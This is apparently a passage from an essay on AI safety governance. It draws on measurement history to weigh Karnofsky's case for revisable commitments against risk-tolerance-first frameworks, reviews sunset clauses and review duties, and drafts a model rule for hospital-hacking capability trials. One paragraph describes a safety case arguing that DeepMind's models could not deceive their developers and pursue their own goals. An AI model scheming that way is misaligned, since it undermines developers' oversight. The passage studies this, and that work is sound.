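Regnault's test could count against a popular thermometer even though nobody knew the correct temperature, and other people could repeat it. Scientists could also switch to air thermometers without permission from the makers of mercury ones. The test did not prove that air thermometers were right, because they could all have shared the same error.

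Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*, in which each stage of knowledge builds on an imperfect earlier one and may correct it. One of Chang's examples, taken from Fahrenheit, shows why a wrong starting point need not do lasting harm. Someone mixes one part of water at 20°C with three parts at 60°C and wants to measure the temperature of the mixture, which should be 50°C. The vessel will warm or cool the mixture unless it starts at the mixture's temperature, which is what they are trying to find out. Chang's solution is to start the vessel at 40°C, halfway between 20°C and 60°C, take a reading, set the vessel to that reading and repeat.

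If the vessel accounts for a fifth of the total heat capacity, the first reading is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 48°C. The second is 49.6°C and the third is 49.92°C. Each round cuts the error to a fifth of what it was, so almost any first guess works.

The chatbot firms' loop in the opening section would have kept them at whatever number they started with. Fahrenheit's loop can improve its readings because four-fifths of each one comes from the water. A provisional criterion can improve in the same way only if each revision depends partly on something other than the criterion and the people who already meet it.

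Regnault's method would work for AI evaluations too. Two teams could write separate sets of tasks to test the same ability and give both to the same models. If a model scored 40% on one set and 70% on the other, neither set could support a threshold of 50%. Close agreement would be encouraging, but models might still do well on both sets by using textbook knowledge that is of little use in practice.

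### The argument for starting early

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, which Holden Karnofsky wrote in December 2024, argues that developers should publish rough commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. Karnofsky was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment and had helped the evaluator METR develop the idea behind Anthropic's first safety policy. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He joined Anthropic in January 2025.

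Karnofsky's argument starts from how AI differs from other industries. Nuclear engineers assess a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor core, and drug companies measure effects on predefined indicators of health. The risks of AI are broader and vaguer, and the most serious ones concern systems that don't exist yet. Good data on whether AI helps people make weapons might not be available until a model can do so, when the danger would already be present. Mature risk management could take decades. Karnofsky thinks that in the meantime, the realistic alternative to rough commitments is hardly any commitments.

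Critics should therefore spend less time on the lack of rigour in early policies. He would rather they asked how often a company revises its policy and whether it lists its open questions and eventually answers them.

An earlier paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), shows how specific a first attempt can be. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If a model's advice would give that person a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer must make sure that users can't get such advice and that terrorists can't steal the model. Otherwise it should not deploy or even store the model. Nobody could run that experiment, but describing it gives evaluators something to approximate with tests they can run, and lets others point out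 where the approximation fails.

Karnofsky accepts that governments can't revise laws the way companies revise policies, because every amendment starts a new political fight. He suggests that legislators require companies to publish their practices, perhaps with outside audits, and leave the details to the companies. California's SB 53 later took much the same approach.

The approach has worked by one of Karnofsky's own measures, since Anthropic went from version 2.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in 21 months. There has been less progress on regulation. In September 2024, Karnofsky thought policymakers might be able to base rules on proven commitments within about two years. In February 2026, he reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that new laws often required a company to have a policy but had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,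 still hopes to move from voluntary practice to law. In November 2026, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should include testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in the companies, and said Anthropic hoped to formalise its own first steps.

### The argument for setting a limit first

To a risk manager, this is the wrong order. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues start with a *risk tolerance*, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Ideally, the tolerance would combine probability and severity, such as a maximum chance per year of a given amount of damage. For now, they would accept a probability attached to a described scenario, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

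The developer then turns the tolerance into two measurable thresholds. A *key risk indicator* might be a score on a hacking test. The matching *key control indicator* is how well the safeguards must work once a model reaches that score. Setting any two of the three values (the tolerance and the two thresholds) determines the third.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 groups a year seek a model's help with an attack, each has a 1% chance of succeeding if it gets that help, and none succeeds without it. That makes 0.2 successful attacks a year. If the tolerance is 0.01 a year, or one attack in a hundred years, the safeguards must stop 95% of the groups. If a better model raises each group's chance to 4%, the safeguards must stop 98.75%. If the developer kept the old safeguards, the risk would quadruple, even though the filters still worked as designed. Campos and colleagues warn that,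 without a stated limit, risk can keep rising in this way while safeguards become less adequate.

They also think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. In US aviation, the regulator, not the airlines, set the one-in-a-billion limit. Ziosi and colleagues describe two limits in British nuclear regulation. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1 million is broadly acceptable.

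An early criterion without such a limit may itself do harm. A table of capability levels and matching safeguards looks much like the work of an aviation regulator, so readers may assume that someone has calculated the risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers find it harder to justify or calibrate safeguards that they haven't tied to a particular accident or harm.

Weak commitments may also take attention away from stronger rules. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter guesses that about 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding went into evaluations and conditional commitments instead of efforts to slow AI development directly. Karnofsky replies that he saw even less political appetite for slowing down. Neither can show what would have happened if those resources had gone toward slowing development.

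Karnofsky provides better evidence that early criteria favour their authors. In 2023 he hoped that companies' voluntary practices would become a floor for regulation if political support was strong. He now observes that policymakers care a great deal about what is feasible without slowing the industry, and find it much easier to require what developers already do. By choosing which safeguards to adopt voluntarily, a company therefore also influences what the law is likely to require of it.

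### Which parts can wait

Karnofsky's best answer to the risk managers is that aviation's figures rest on decades of flights and crashes. But in the example above, the number of groups and their chances of success are guesses. A developer that published such a calculation could create more unearned confidence than one that admitted it didn't know. Campos and colleagues recognise the difficulty, and suggest surveying experts about each step of a scenario and grounding their estimates in measurements.

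But the lack of data mainly makes it hard to *estimate* the risk. Even before anyone can measure the chance of such an attack, a government can decide that it won't accept more than one in a hundred years. Companies don't need better science to appoint an auditor either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in the revised *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave the best existing practices 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing risk. They suggest that methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet, whereas governance methods exist but most companies haven't adopted them. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit. Karnofsky's argument is a much better justification for rough tests than for governance gaps like that.

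Critics make the strong objection that a company free to revise a commitment can also drop it. A LessWrong commenter argues that nobody has committed to pausing if they "can simply change the commitment any time". Karnofsky, who led the revision that dropped Anthropic's pause commitment, answers that he always regarded the first policy as a draft, and would have pushed for a far less ambitious one had he known that people would treat it as sacred.

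Karnofsky also says that the commitment to ASL-3 safeguards got many busy teams at Anthropic to cooperate on filters that he believes the company would not otherwise have built. But declaring that a model had reached the next level would have forced the company to slow down drastically, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

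This is one insider's account, but it is plausible and against his employer's interest. He concludes that goals should be ambitious but achievable. His account is at least as good a reason to have someone outside the company do the judging, which the new policy only partly does. Williams and Freund welcome the company's willingness to keep revising, but also object that it is still "grading its own homework".

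Revising a test is different from revising the requirement it serves. Regnault changed his mind about thermometers but kept the requirement that one situation should have one temperature. In February 2026, Anthropic changed both how it would judge danger and what it would do on finding it. Experience with a test can show that the test is bad, but it can't show that people should tolerate more harm. It is therefore reasonable to adopt a rough test now, provided that its results could reveal its faults and someone with no stake in a lenient answer can replace it. A public body should set the limit on harm, which should not change just because the test does. A rough test is harder to defend if a stricter, workable rule is already available.

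### Keeping a criterion open to revision

Rule-makers have several ways to make revision more likely, all of which have costs.

| Device | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A rule that survives through neglect | Firms can't plan, and opponents can win by doing nothing |
| Named body with a duty to review | Everyone leaving the work to someone else | A scheduled opportunity for lobbying |
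| Recorded reason | A figure that outlives its purpose | The authors have to admit to guesswork |
| Reference to a dated version | Changes that no public body approved | The rule falls behind |
| Stated consequence if a standard is late | Missed deadlines | A rushed standard, or a penalty for firms that didn't cause the delay |

Expiry dates, often called sunset clauses, can force a decision, but they don't ensure that the evidence determines the result. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an end date of December 2005, then made 14 of them permanent and repeatedly extended the other two. The government used one of these two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, until Congress stopped the practice in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 was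 due to expire after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until 2001. In contrast, the US ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004, while researchers were still arguing over whether it had worked.

A duty to review can become a formality. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office examined how nine federal agencies reviewed their existing rules. Reviews required by law most often led to no change, and agencies acted more often after reviews they had chosen to do, partly because they choose rules they already suspect are faulty. In Texas, a commission reports on whether a state agency should continue, and the agency closes on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Since 1977 the state has abolished dozens of agencies this way and kept most of the others, often with changes. The reviewers of computing thresholds have less leverage, since California's can only recommend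 a new figure and the European Commission has no deadline.

For AI, a fixed review date may come too late. Safety engineers often present their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting, which they keep up to date for as long as the system exists (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the abilities needed to deceive their developers and pursue their own goals. It recommends asking how long such an argument remains valid and why, and which observed behaviour would invalidate it. That behaviour can then trigger a review at any time, which matters because the developer is working to improve some of the abilities that the argument assumes are missing.

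Recording the reasons for each revision is the easiest safeguard. A dated changelog like Anthropic's helps outsiders tell whether a change reflects learning or backsliding. Having to give reasons also affects people inside the company. After Anthropic published its case that it met ASL-3, Karnofsky noticed that staff who discussed loosening a filter often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

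Referring to a dated version of a standard keeps a law's content fixed, but the law can fall behind as the standard is updated. In April 2024 the US Justice Department required state and local governments to make their websites meet version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which dates from 2018, although version 2.2 had come out six months earlier. Colorado's AI law stays current by accepting each framework's latest version without review. A regulator could name a dated version and adopt later ones by public notice, after checking what has changed.

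Attaching consequences to missed deadlines can work very well. In 1984 Congress barred companies from burying untreated hazardous waste unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards by certain dates, the last in May 1990. The agency had often missed ordinary deadlines, but it issued the main standards largely on schedule. Companies that produced waste wanted the standards finished, because otherwise they would have had nowhere to put it. A court later struck down part of the final rule, so the standards issued on time were not all sound. The threat also has to be credible, and the EU weakened its own by postponing its fixed dates for high-risk AI just days before the first one arrived.

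### Rewriting one clause

Under a rule that "models shall pass applicable dangerous-capability evaluations", a developer could decide which evaluations apply, write them and choose the pass mark. If no evaluation exists for some danger, none applies, and the model complies automatically.

Different dangers need different evidence, so a better rule would take them one at a time. For break-ins at hospitals, an invented regulator might write:

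1. A developer may release a model only if, with its safeguards in place, fewer than 1 in 100 people without security training could use it to break into a typical hospital network within a month.
2. The developer must show this with a trial that follows version 1.0 of the regulator's protocol, dated 1 March 2027, and must report every trial it has started.
3. An assessor whom the regulator chooses decides whether the trial is valid and whether the model meets the limit, and publishes the reasons.
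4. If no valid trial exists, the developer may offer the model only to users whom the regulator has approved, and must monitor how they use it.
5. The regulator must publish its reasons for the limit. By 1 March 2029, or within 60 days of a break-in that the trials had suggested was unlikely, it must confirm or replace the limit and the protocol. If it misses either deadline, the protocol lapses and paragraph 4 applies.

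The first paragraph replaces "pass" with an ability and a number, which prevents the developer from choosing an easy test. The number is what Campos and colleagues call a key risk indicator, so the regulator's published reasons should show how it follows from a limit on actual harm. The estimate of how many people would try, which that calculation needs, will be partly a guess.

The second paragraph specifies the required evidence. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 people would succeed, a trial needs 299 participants, all of whom fail. A limit of 1 in 20 would need only 59. The regulator might choose the weaker limit to save money, but it would have to do so openly. The duty to report every trial prevents a developer from repeating the trial until the model passes by chance. A model exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing one trial, but about a 22% chance of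 passing at least one of five.

The criterion depends heavily on what "valid" means. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) proposes that a test fails if a system without the ability can satisfy it, or if the test can't single out a system that has the ability. The protocol could apply this by adding two comparison groups that work without the model. The first would be professional security testers, who should usually get into the practice network. If they can't, the network is too hard, and the failure of untrained people using the model shows nothing about the model. The second would be untrained people, who should almost always fail. If they don't, the network is too easy. A second team could also repeat the trial on a different network, as Regnault did with thermometers made of different glass.

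*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that evaluators should state in advance what they want to infer from a score and which conditions the inference depends on, then limit their conclusion to what the evidence supports. Here the assessor could draw a conclusion about hospitals but not about power stations. The assessor would still have to judge whether paid volunteers try as hard as criminals, and whether someone will soon find a better way to prompt the model.

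Under the third paragraph, the developer can't look for a lenient assessor. This protects the judgement from the kind of pressure Karnofsky described. However, qualified assessors are scarce, so some developers would have to wait for one.

The fourth paragraph prevents a missing test from counting as a pass. It does not ban the model, because approved users, such as hospital security teams, may need it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Developers would also have a reason to help create a valid trial, since it could open the wider market to them. But an assessor who dislikes restricting a useful model might be tempted to call a weak trial valid, so the assessor's reasons have to be public.

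The last paragraph keeps the limit from staying in force after its justification has lapsed. Since a missed review makes the rule stricter, nobody can weaken it by stalling. But developers would face a stricter rule whenever the regulator was late, and they could fairly ask the legislature to give the regulator enough staff to finish on time. Someone must also decide whether a particular break-in is the kind that the trials suggested was unlikely. If the intruder was a professional who used the model to save a few hours, the trials of untrained people may have been right, and the regulator may need a different rule for professionals.
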